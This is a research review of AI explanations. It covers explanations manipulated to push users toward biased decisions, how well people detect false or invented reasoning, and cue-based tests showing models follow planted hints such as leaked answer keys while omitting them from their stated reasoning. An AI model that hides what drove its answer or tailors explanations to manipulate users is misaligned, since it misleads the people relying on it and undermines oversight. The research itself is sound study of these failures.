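In the first evaluation, Li and Yin acted as someone who wanted decisions to disadvantage a group. In the income task, the target decision was that men earned more than $50,000 and women did not. In the reoffending task, it was that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. The targets for the text tasks depended on a text's political leaning and whom it attacked. New participants saw either the manipulated explanations or ordinary ones from LIME or SHAP, and everyone saw the same AI predictions for the same cases.

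The researchers compared how often participants made each kind of error about each group. In the income task, for example, a false positive means judging that someone earns more than $50,000 when they don't. In the income and reoffending tasks, participants who saw manipulated explanations had a significantly larger gap between the groups' false positive rates. The evidence for a larger gap was only marginal in the toxicity task. In the bias task, the significant difference was in false negatives.

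So the manipulation did not make decisions more unfair by every measure. With two measures for each of four tasks, an occasional significant result might occur by chance, but three is more than chance would usually produce. The result is also notable because the behaviour model was only moderately accurate and had no information about the particular person reading the explanation.

#### What participants noticed

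Participants also rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including how well they aligned with the participant's own rationale. In most tasks, participants rated the manipulated explanations about the same as the ordinary ones for alignment, transparency, usefulness and trust. The toxicity task was a partial exception, since participants trusted the AI less with the manipulated explanations than with LIME's.

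People's decisions therefore shifted even though the explanations didn't feel closer to their own reasoning. A felt match cannot be the only way an explanation influences a decision. The weights may also influence decisions by directing attention. Someone who sees a long bar next to "hours worked" may think harder about that feature and less about the others, without asking whether they would have chosen it themselves. Li and Yin allowed for this by including a term in their behaviour model for how an explanation redirects attention to the features it highlights.

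This seems to conflict with the experiment by Yang, Kagawa and Baba, in which closer explanations did raise trust and satisfaction. The designs may explain the difference. Each of Li and Yin's participants saw only one type of explanation and rated it at the end, so they had nothing to compare it with, while Yang, Kagawa and Baba showed each person all five settings. Yang, Kagawa and Baba's explanations were also designed to match the user more closely, whereas Li and Yin's were designed to produce the target decision. There may also have been a difference in ratings that Li and Yin's experiment didn't detect.

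For someone trying to protect users, the low detection rate matters more than the exact mechanism, because asking users whether an explanation looks odd would have missed most of these manipulations.

#### Using the same method to help

In a second evaluation, Li and Yin used the same search to improve people's decisions. For each case, they used a statistical method to combine the AI's recommendation with people's independent judgement. Their target was this combined answer, which was generally more accurate than either alone. If the target differed from the AI's recommendation, they searched for weights that would lead people to reject that recommendation.

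Participants who saw these explanations were significantly more accurate than those who saw LIME or SHAP explanations in the income, reoffending and bias tasks. Accuracy did not improve significantly in the toxicity task, where participants with ordinary explanations were already right more than 80% of the time. Again, participants did not rate the altered explanations differently.

The explanations helped because the target contained information about when the AI was likely to be wrong, and the weights conveyed it. But the explanations did not describe how the AI had reached its recommendation. Jacovi and Goldberg's fictional system, which highlights punctuation when it is wrong, would help people in the same way.

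Fukuchi and Yamada (2024), in *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?*, review their own attempts to do this openly as a design method. Nudge-XAI uses a model of the user to predict how showing or emphasising an explanation will affect a decision, then chooses what to show to lead users to better decisions without coercing them. The problem is that users have to rely on the designer's idea of a better decision. Li and Yin used the same procedure with different targets to produce helpful and harmful explanations, and participants generally could not tell either kind from an ordinary explanation.

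### When fitting the explanation to the user helps

There are honest reasons to fit an explanation to its reader. When people explain an event, they rarely list every cause. They choose the causes that will be useful to the listener. An AI explanation that lists everything can be tiring to read and easy to ignore. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an AI system could make a similar selection.

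Their participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with help from an AI system. The system highlighted the ten words that LIME identified as contributing most to each prediction. Some of these words, such as "masterpiece", made sense, while others, such as "this" and "to", were uninformative. A second, simpler model predicted which words people would consider relevant, and the system greyed out the rest.

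In the first study, with 118 people, one group started by writing down the words they thought were important in ten sample reviews, while another said whether they agreed with words that the AI had highlighted. The system then used this input to personalise its explanations. Compared with a group that saw ordinary explanations, both groups found the AI more useful and felt they understood it better. But they were not significantly more accurate, and they accepted about as many wrong predictions. The group that wrote down its own words did slightly worse, though this could have been chance. These participants had named only 11 words each on average, mostly positive ones, so the system sometimes greyed out words that mattered.

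Lai and colleagues suspected that their choice of reviews had distorted the result, since everyone had judged the same 20 reviews and most of the mistakes were on two of them. In a second study, with 161 people, they randomly selected reviews for some participants. They also replaced the personal input with the majority view of people from the first study. With random reviews, accuracy rose from 74.6% to 81.8%, and over-reliance, the share of wrong AI predictions that participants accepted, fell from 44.4% to 31.5%. With the original 20 reviews, they again found no improvement.

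The improvement appeared when the system used a panel's idea of relevance, but the personalised version produced no such gain. The result is promising, but it isn't evidence that explanations should match the individual user. The two studies also used different reviews, so they can't show which approach is better.

The reduction in over-reliance makes sense because the system could only grey out words that LIME had identified. It could not add words or change their weights. When the AI was wrong, many of the words behind its prediction were irrelevant. Greying them out raised the share of highlighted words that supported the correct answer from 35.9% to 43.5%. Participants could then see how little sensible evidence the AI had for its wrong answer. A system that could substitute the user's own reasons, as in the experiment by Yang, Kagawa and Baba, would hide this lack of evidence.

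Selection can still hide the real cause. Lai and colleagues list loan officers among the people who might use their method, and suggest asking them to rank features by importance. The officer in the earlier example would rank the debt ratio highly and the postcode near the bottom. The system might then grey out the postcode, even though it drove the rejection. An auditor looking for discrimination would rank the postcode highly, and Lai and colleagues mention it as a feature that a selective explanation should emphasise in that case.

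The researchers acknowledge a "fundamental tension" between selecting reasons and reporting them faithfully. Greying out a word is more faithful than hiding it, because readers can still see that the AI used it. The researchers also argue that people should keep control over what they see. The people who gave input had reasonable intuitions about film reviews, and the researchers say it is unclear whether input from people who know little about the task would also reduce over-reliance.

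#### Starting from the user's own reasoning

Another approach is to ask people for their reasons openly and then comment on them. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, compared two assistants on a simulated investment platform. RecommendAI suggested which funds to buy or sell. ExtendAI asked users to write down their plan and the reasons for it, then returned the text with feedback inserted in bold. The researchers instructed it to point out blind spots, such as a lack of diversification, but not to recommend specific funds. Both assistants used the GPT-4o language model.

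The 21 participants, most of whom had invested in such funds before, used both assistants. After using ExtendAI, they held an average of 3 more countries in their portfolios, compared with 2.3 more after RecommendAI. RecommendAI was slightly better at spreading investments across sectors. ExtendAI's main advantage was that people's confidence matched the outcome better:

| Share of participants who were | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
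|---|---|---|
| Confident before seeing the outcome | 86% | 67% |
| Satisfied after seeing the outcome | 43% | 67% |

The study is too small to support firm conclusions, and Reicherts and colleagues report only descriptive statistics. Satisfaction also depended on how the simulated market moved. But the interviews suggest why building on someone's reasoning could help. Some participants found ExtendAI's feedback easier to check because they had already gathered information and thought about the decision. One said that RecommendAI's suggestions seemed to come from a black box.

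ExtendAI also avoids one of the problems with a hidden match. Its users typed the reasons themselves, so they have no cause to think the assistant reached them independently, and they know the overlap isn't evidence that their plan is right. The useful part of the response is what the assistant adds or disputes.

But participants tended to ignore suggestions from either assistant that did not fit their thinking. For instance, some were trying to profit from recent economic news and dismissed ExtendAI's advice on diversification as too general. People who were still making up their minds said the feedback helped, but those who already had a detailed plan got less from it. One admitted that someone with a strong belief will treat contrary information as noise, even when it isn't.

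Others took the feedback as approval. One participant recalled "looking for sentences confirming my strategy", and another said that having the assistant confirm their thinking would make them overconfident. Some felt reassured when ExtendAI agreed with them, even though they knew it had started from their own words.

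## Can people tell when a convincing explanation is wrong or invented?

Most participants who saw altered feature weights noticed nothing wrong, but weights give a reader little to check compared with a written explanation. When a written explanation supports a wrong answer, people sometimes catch the mistake, mainly if they know the material, have something to compare the explanation with, or see it contradict itself. They seem to do worse when the answer is correct and only the reasons are invented.

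If the explanation cites high debts but the applicant's debts are low, the loan officer can catch the mistake by reading the file. If the debts are high but the system rejected the applicant because of their postcode, nothing in the file contradicts the explanation. Most experiments test whether people notice wrong answers, but someone who is good at that may still miss invented reasons.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

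Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people science problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering institutes. The participants had finished high school, but most could not solve the problems. Each person saw an AI system's answers to eight problems, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong.

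The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only DeepSeek R1's answers. The other groups also saw either R1's full chain of thought, a summary of it, a justification arguing that the answer was correct, or arguments both for and against the answer. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the justifications and the two-sided arguments after R1 had answered.

Palod and colleagues measured what they call false trust:

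$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers that participants judged correct}}{\text{all answers that participants judged correct}}$$

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
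| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

False trust was highest when participants saw no explanation. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's summary that chains of thought and one-sided justifications increased false trust. A footnote attributes the result to participants' limited knowledge. The measure depends on how many right and wrong answers people accept. Participants who saw the chain of thought accepted as many wrong answers as those who saw only the answer, but they also accepted more right ones, so wrong answers made up a smaller share of what they accepted.

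The paper also describes these explanations as persuasive but not informative. That fits the one-sided justifications better than the chains of thought, since only the justifications came with a higher acceptance of wrong answers, and the increase was just four points. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference between two groups would have to be around 14 points to stand out from chance, and probably more, because each person gave several of the judgements. None of the differences for wrong answers is that large. The rise in acceptance of right answers, from 60% to about 75%, comes closest to being a clear effect.

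The safer conclusion is that participants in every group were bad at spotting wrong answers, accepting about half of them. Even the two most accurate groups judged only 60% of all answers correctly, when guessing would have given 50%.

Most of these participants had no solution of their own to compare with the explanation. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) studied people who knew something important that the AI did not. Its 752 participants acted as hiring managers and predicted whether candidates would be hired. In the first 20 rounds, the participants and the AI knew each candidate's ratings for education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which counted for more than either of the others. The researchers told them plainly that the AI didn't have this rating.

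In each round, participants made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again. Some saw only the recommendation, while others also saw brief or extensive reasoning. Once participants had the extra rating of personality fit, their final decisions agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time without reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. Participants knew the reasoning could not have taken personality fit into account, but seeing the reasoning still made them more likely to agree with the AI.

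This did some harm, although the study may overstate it. The extra rating improved participants' accuracy by 18.2 points when they saw no reasoning, 16.2 points with brief reasoning and 15.0 points with extensive reasoning. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning crowded out what participants knew. But they also report that the reasoning had made participants slightly more accurate in the first 20 rounds, by encouraging them to follow an AI that performed better than they did. Their smaller improvement may therefore be partly due to higher starting accuracy. The rise in agreement is firmer evidence, because it comes from a direct comparison of the groups.

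The AI's reasoning in that experiment was incomplete but not written to mislead. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations that argued for false verdicts. The 589 participants rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict and could then change their rating. Some also saw an explanation from GPT-3, an older language model.

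Adding an explanation to a wrong verdict misled people further, but the verdict alone had the larger effect. A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points and lowered belief in true ones by about 1.7. Adding an explanation raised belief in the false headlines by a further 0.3 points and lowered belief in the true ones by a further 0.7.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This doesn't necessarily mean that false reasons are more convincing than true ones. If someone already believes a true headline, an honest explanation can't raise their rating much, but an explanation that calls the headline false can lower it a lot. The researchers had also selected explanations closely related to the headlines, so a typical GPT-3 explanation may have been less persuasive.

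### What helps people notice

People can only find a mistake in an explanation if they read it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* that many don't. Participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, then saw an AI's suggestion and decided again. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the opposite of the AI's suggestion. Of the participants who saw that explanation, 87% did not follow the instruction.

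The researchers admit that they hid it too well. It also came in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. But the 283 participants in the analysis spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. An explanation that comes with the expected verdict may therefore get the least scrutiny. The loan officer, for example, has already decided to turn the applicant down before reading "debt ratio."

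When the AI disagreed with participants, they switched to its suggestion 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell the difference. However, these figures include people who saw no explanation. Among participants with no experience of AI, those who read written explanations switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. The explanations seem to have made them more willing to follow the AI without helping them decide when to follow it, though the researchers did not test this comparison statistically.

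#### Knowing the material

In the science-problem experiment, participants said whether they could solve each problem before they saw the AI's answer. Among people who saw only the answer, those who said they immediately knew the solution judged the AI's answer correctly 80% of the time. Those who thought they could solve the problem with more time were right 47% of the time, about the same as those who said they couldn't solve it.

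In the headline experiment, people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a topic were more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as a reason. Someone who follows the news may feel knowledgeable about vaccines but not know any fact that rules out a false claim about them, unlike a physics student who has already worked out the answer to a problem.

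#### Seeing a contradiction

A reader who knows nothing about a subject can still notice when an explanation contradicts itself. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT and found that they treated contradictions as a warning sign. In a follow-up experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions. Explanations made them more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, but they accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent.

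ChatGPT had produced the contradictions in that experiment by accident, so they appeared only with certain questions. Danry and colleagues found something similar with faulty logic. Deceptive explanations were less successful at making people believe false headlines when the reasons would not have supported the verdict even if they were true. But faulty logic made no significant difference when the explanation argued that a true headline was false.

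Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, showed 68 people answers to factual questions, along with a chain of thought that was either sound or deliberately flawed. One question asked whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The AI correctly answered no, but the flawed version of its reasoning started by placing Miami in California. Participants trusted the information less when the reasoning was flawed (3.81 out of 5, compared with 4.09) and accepted fewer answers (86%, compared with 94%).

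This is good evidence that people notice some mistakes, because the researchers kept the flawed and sound versions similar in length and structure. But people who notice a flaw in an explanation still don't know whether to reject the answer. In the Miami example, the answer was correct, so anyone who rejected it because of the flaw was wrong to do so.

The researchers also ended some explanations with a sentence stating that the model was confident or unsure. Participants accepted 96% of answers when the explanation ended confidently and 84% when it ended with doubt. The researchers added these sentences to both sound and flawed reasoning, and the sentences influenced participants at least as much as a mistake in the reasoning did.

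Participants said they read the explanations to check the AI's logic. One looked at whether it had considered "certain things that I was thinking about". Checking whether an explanation matches the reader's own thinking can expose one that leaves out something the reader considers important, but an explanation that includes everything the reader had in mind will pass.

#### Having something to compare it with

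Readers can also find mistakes by comparing an explanation with evidence, even if they don't already know the answer. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI provided links to sources. A fact-checking study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also gave participants evidence, which they often used to identify explanations that were persuasive but misleading. Explanations did not increase over-reliance in that study.

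Readers can check some explanations using only the information in the question. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered such questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They got 48.5% right when they saw only the AI's prediction and 72.5% when they also saw an explanation from a language model. With the explanation, they accepted more of the AI's correct predictions and recovered from more of its wrong ones. Explanations from experts raised accuracy only to 55.5%.

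This result is much better than the one for the science problems, which may be because the tasks differ. LSAT questions mostly test reasoning about a short text, so readers can check an explanation against the text in front of them. Someone who has forgotten calculus can't check an integral, however clearly the AI explains it.

An explanation can also include an opposing view. Palod and colleagues compare their two-sided arguments to peer review, where reviewers list a paper's strengths and weaknesses and someone else makes the decision. The group that saw these arguments accepted the fewest wrong answers, and accepted more right answers than the group that saw only the answer. But its overall accuracy was 60.4%, the same as for the group that saw the chain of thought, because it also rejected more right answers than that group did. The two-sided arguments are therefore more useful if accepting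 a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

The arguments against an answer can be weak. For one integral that the AI had solved correctly, the argument against the answer was that it would be different if someone had calculated a term as −1 instead of 1, which nobody had done. Readers who can't do the calculation can't tell this from a real objection, and even those who can may start to doubt themselves. Among people who said they knew the solution, those who saw both sides judged 62% of answers correctly, compared with 80% for those who saw only the answer, though this comparison probably rests on few responses.

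Two-sided arguments would also do little to help the loan officer whose model relies on postcodes. The argument for rejection would be based on the applicant's debts, and the argument against might be based on a steady job. Both are about whether the bank *should* reject the applicant, so the officer could weigh them carefully and still learn nothing about why the model rejected the applicant.

### Invented reasons for an acceptable answer

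*Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people notice false reasons when the output may still be good. The researchers asked 99 people to imagine being a reporter who uses AI to find a headline. GPT-3.5 suggested the headlines and justified them in different ways. For some headlines, the researchers instructed the model to give a completely false account of its reasoning.

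Participants first rated each response separately, from 1 to 5. Their trust did not differ significantly between the types of response (p = 0.60), and most ratings were favourable. They then ranked responses side by side and put the false justifications below the ordinary ones. People seem to notice a difference when they can compare both versions, but in everyday use they usually see only one.

However, the participants may not have detected that the justifications were false. A model that has to avoid its usual explanation will probably produce a less relevant one, and people may have ranked it lower for that reason. The ordinary justifications were also just the model's account of itself, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge may be inaccurate. The ranking therefore can't show that people preferred the more faithful explanation.

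In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) used explanations that could not have been faithful, because no AI was making the predictions. Their 80 participants guessed whether songs had finished first or last in the Eurovision Song Contest. They then saw predictions, supposedly from an AI, that the researchers had arranged to be right half the time. Half the participants also saw an explanation with each prediction. To produce it, the researchers chose a line of the lyrics at random, told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most, and had it write an explanation around the line.

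Participants could have recognized that some of these explanations were wrong, because the researchers had told them that the AI was trained on artists' names, countries and lyrics. For example, one explanation referred to a singer's "emotive delivery" and the song's upbeat tempo. Most of the 23 people who commented on the explanations found them at least somewhat plausible, and none pointed out that the AI couldn't have known about the delivery or tempo.

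But finding the explanations plausible did not make people follow them. Participants switched to the AI's prediction in only about 8% of the cases where it disagreed with them, whether or not they saw explanations. Those who saw explanations reported slightly more trust, but only 31 people filled in the trust questionnaire, and the study was too small to find significant differences. People may have trusted their own taste in music more than the explanations.

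In the science-problem experiment, participants said after each problem whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided justifications but only 56.5% of the chains of thought. A separate model that had no part in finding the answers wrote the justifications. Some participants may have thought the question was about how *anyone* would reach the answer, which a tidy justification explains better than pages of rough work. Even so, a company that used this question to choose between explanations would have picked the type least connected to how the AI actually reached its answer.

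People also misread how the parts of a chain of thought relate, even though it comes from the model that gave the answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked people to identify which step in a chain of thought had influenced a later one. The researchers determined the correct answers with counterfactual measurements, which examine what would have happened if the text had been different. Participants were right 29% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. Even on questions where participants largely agreed, the majority's choice was right only 42% of the time.

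This is stronger evidence than the ratings, because the questions had correct answers regardless of anyone's opinion of the text. The low score on questions with high agreement shows that readers often shared the same mistaken idea of how the reasoning fitted together, and were not only confused by messy writing. Presumably they read the reasoning as they would read a person's argument.

If people could tell which explanations were faithful, they could use those to predict what a model would do next and ignore the rest. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. With the explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

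The loan officer would probably feel the same after reading about the debt ratio. The explanation is consistent, agrees with the file and covers what the officer had in mind, so it would show none of the usual warning signs. The officer might do better by comparing explanations across applicants. One Eurovision participant said that each explanation sounded plausible by itself but that they contradicted one another. If the bank's model kept approving people from other postcodes with higher debt ratios, the officer would have reason to doubt that debt explained this rejection. A more direct check would be to change the postcode and run the application again.

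## How often do models leave out what actually moved them?

Researchers test language models much as the bank could by changing the postcode. They add something to a question, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions the addition. One such test in early 2026 covered twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download. When an addition changed a model's answer, the model's reasoning failed to acknowledge it 10% to 60% of the time, depending on the model. The visible answer, which is what most users read, omitted it even more often.

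### How the cue test works

In an invented example, researchers ask a model 500 multiple-choice questions with four options each and record its answers. They then ask the same questions again, adding a cue, which is a line saying that the answer key gives a particular wrong option. The model changes its answer on 120 questions, switching to the cued option on 100 and to a different one on 20. The researchers read its explanations for those 100 switches to the cued option and find that 40 mention the answer key, so the acknowledgement rate is 40%.

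Some of those 100 answers might have changed anyway, because models don't always answer the same way twice. The 20 stray switches were spread over two options, about 10 each, so roughly 10 of the switches to the cued option were probably chance too. If none of those 10 explanations mentioned the answer key, the share that mentioned it among the remaining 90 is 40/90, or 44%.

The test doesn't require access to the model's internals, and the researchers know what changed the answer because they added it themselves. But the test covers only that one cause. Barez and colleagues point out that a low rate of mentioning it indicates unfaithful explanations, while a high rate doesn't guarantee that the other reasons in the text had any effect. The test also ignores every question on which the answer stayed the same, so it would miss a model that kept its answer and changed only its reasons to suit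 the user.

#### Earlier versions

Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023. They put worked examples before each question and arranged the options so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B for the real question. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36% and the explanations never mentioned the pattern. *The Case for CoT Unfaithfulness Is Overstated* explains that the design compares cases where the written reasoning is roughly the same but the answers differ, so the reasoning can't be the only thing that determines the answer.

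Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut Claude models' chains of thought short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased them, and checked whether the answers changed. If a model gives the same answer without half of its reasoning, the answer probably didn't depend much on that half. The results varied a lot by task and by model size. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, a model with 13 billion parameters depended on its reasoning more than both smaller and larger models did.

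Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, applied a similar test to 16 recent models by removing one sentence of reasoning at a time. On maths problems, this changed the answer 88% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini, but only 9% for GPT-5.4 and 5% for Claude Opus 4.6. They call reasoning that makes so little difference "decorative". That may be too harsh, because removing one reason would also make little difference if the remaining ones were enough, just as people with several good reasons for a conclusion don't usually abandon it when they lose one. Asked whether a review that read "very, very slow" was negative, GPT-5.4 gave several reasons, any one of which was enough.

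The loan officer needs to know whether the written steps leave something out, but editing the text only shows whether those steps affect the model's answer.

### Rates in recent models

Many later tests build on *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study from Anthropic that used six types of cue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cues that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on twelve open-weight models with 498 questions, mostly at university level or above. The cues changed 10,276 answers, not counting one cue that only reordered the options. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the models acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of these cases. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not acknowledge cues noticeably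 more often.

The type of cue made a large difference:

| What the cue said | Acknowledgement rate |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question's metadata list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% |

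Models left out the influence of social pressure most often and that of cues involving rule-breaking least often. Young had expected them to leave out the subtler cues, such as metadata, most often.

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged cues 74.8% of the time in this study, nearly twice the rate in the Anthropic study. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the new cues were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier study, and that the judges used different criteria. Because the two rates differ so much, neither should be treated as a fixed property of the model.

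#### Models released in 2026

Anthropic reported in 2025 that its newer models mostly ignored such cues, which would make the test useless. In *Hint-Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly Work*, Redwood Research (2026) tested thirty models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, and found that all of them still followed some wrong cues. GPT-5 had fairly often mentioned the cues it followed, but the GPT-5.6 models rarely did, even though they followed wrong cues more often than most of the other models.

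For the newer closed models, the researchers could read only summaries of the reasoning, which may have left out some mentions of cues. An automated research system ran the experiments, and the person who directed it was about 85% confident in the basic conclusions.

All thirty models were more likely to acknowledge a cue when it was wrong than when it was right. The median gap was 34 percentage points. Part of this was an artefact, because a model that gets a question wrong once may get it right on a second try without any help from the cue. After the researchers removed questions where this had happened, the gap was still 19 points. (Most models had few such questions to begin with, so the individual figures are noisy.)

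One possible reason is that a right answer is easier to defend on its merits than a wrong one, so the model can argue for it without mentioning the cue. If the same holds when the cue is the user's opinion, users who are right would often get what looks like independent confirmation from a model that was following them.

#### The user's opinion as a cue

Researchers have tested the user's own opinion less than the cue names suggest. Young's "sycophancy" cue is the professor's opinion. Deferring to an expert can be sensible, and citing one makes an answer look better supported, so a model has less reason to leave out the professor's opinion than the user's.

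Redwood Research did use the user's opinion as a cue, with the user saying that they think the answer is a certain option but are curious to hear what the model thinks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever followed this cue when the user was wrong, although it often followed leaked grading code. This is reassuring about its answers, but it leaves few cases in which to check whether its explanations disclose the user's influence, and the 53.9% for the professor is not a good substitute.

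Hints should also sway a model least on exam questions, because those have a right answer. Whether to lend to a borderline applicant is less clear-cut, so a loan officer's hint might have more influence.

#### Without a planted cue

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary questions by asking models to compare two things, then asking again with the order reversed. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly said no, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina is in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often said no again, this time arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents, which also seems reasonable to someone who hasn't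 read the first answer.

The researchers counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model consistently gave contradictory answers that fit a general bias towards yes or no. Of the 4,834 pairs, 13.49% were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. The bias doesn't come only from approval training, since Llama 3.1 70B showed it in 3.25% of pairs before any such training.

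These rates are much lower than those from the cue test, partly because they are shares of all the pairs, while the cue test counts only answers that a cue has changed. Unacknowledged influence in Young's study comes to about 10% of all the runs with the five cues in the table above. That is still much higher than the rates for the best models in the study by Arcuschin and colleagues, as one would expect when researchers plant misleading cues.

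The evidence for a hidden bias is also less direct here, because nobody planted the cause. Reversing a question might lead a model to recall different facts, and so to give a different answer without any hidden bias. Arcuschin and colleagues think it unlikely that this fully explains the different answers, partly because they found traces of the bias inside the models before the reasoning began.

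### The reasoning may mention a cue that the answer omits

In one of Redwood Research's transcripts, DeepSeek-R1 was asked whether a court hearing a contract dispute would admit evidence of an earlier spoken agreement on price. The metadata listed B as the answer. In its chain of thought, the model worked through the legal rule, then noted that the metadata listed B and that it should align with that. Its visible answer gave the legal argument for B but left out the metadata, so a lawyer who read only the answer would have had no reason to suspect that the metadata had played a part.

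Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, measured how often this happens. The study searched for words related to the cue, such as "professor" or "metadata", in 10,506 cases where one of the twelve open-weight models had given the cued answer:

| Where the cue appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and visible answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
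| Neither | 11.8% |

The models differed widely. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, mentioned the cue in its reasoning 93% of the time but in none of its 819 visible answers. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the cue in its reasoning and then left it out of its answer in only 19.6% of cases. Of the cues, models disclosed the professor's opinion most openly, mentioning it in both the reasoning and the answer 58.8% of the time.

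Searching for words is a crude method. A long chain of thought is more likely to contain "source" or "evaluation" for an unrelated reason, which would exaggerate the gap. The questions also asked models only to select an answer, so some visible answers may have omitted the cue because they gave few reasons. But these problems seem unlikely to account for more than half of the cases.

Companies often hide the raw reasoning, which leaves their customers closer to someone who reads only the visible answer. A bank that buys such a product could get an explanation that cites only debt ratios, even when the raw reasoning openly mentions the applicant's postcode.

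### Why the method of scoring matters

In the contract case, two judge models disagreed about whether R1's chain of thought acknowledged the cue. Claude 3 Opus decided that it did, because it mentioned the metadata and the need to align with it. Claude Opus 4.8 decided that it did not, on the grounds that the legal argument would have led to B anyway and the metadata only confirmed it. But the test includes only questions where the model chose a different option without the cue. Unless R1's answer changed by chance, the legal argument would not have led it to B without the metadata. A plausible argument can mislead a judge that reads only the text, just as it can mislead a person.

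*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A keyword search gave an acknowledgement rate of 74.4%. Passing the cases it missed to a panel of three language models raised the rate to 82.6%. In the third method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answer *depended* on the cue in every case, which gave a rate of 69.7%.

For the professor's opinion, the rate was 97.3% with the keyword search and panel but 53.9% with Claude Sonnet 4. The two methods disagreed on 885 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 was stricter in all but 2. In many of these cases, the model presumably mentioned the professor and then gave what looked like its own argument for the professor's answer. Such an explanation reveals that the model saw the opinion but not that the opinion decided the answer, so whether it is honest depends on what the reader needs.

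The scoring method even changes which models look best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of twelve with the keyword search and panel, but seventh when Claude Sonnet 4 did the scoring. Comparing rates from two studies that scored explanations differently is therefore close to meaningless. A large difference within one study, such as the one between Seed-1.6-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, is more informative.

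#### Leaving something out versus getting it wrong

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the cue test, arguing that every explanation simplifies, so one that doesn't mention a cue may be incomplete rather than false. They tested three small models from the Llama and Gemma families, for which the cue test labelled at least 80% of explanations unfaithful. Other measures gave more favourable results. For one Llama model, at least half of the explanations they could check contained a step that affected the answer.

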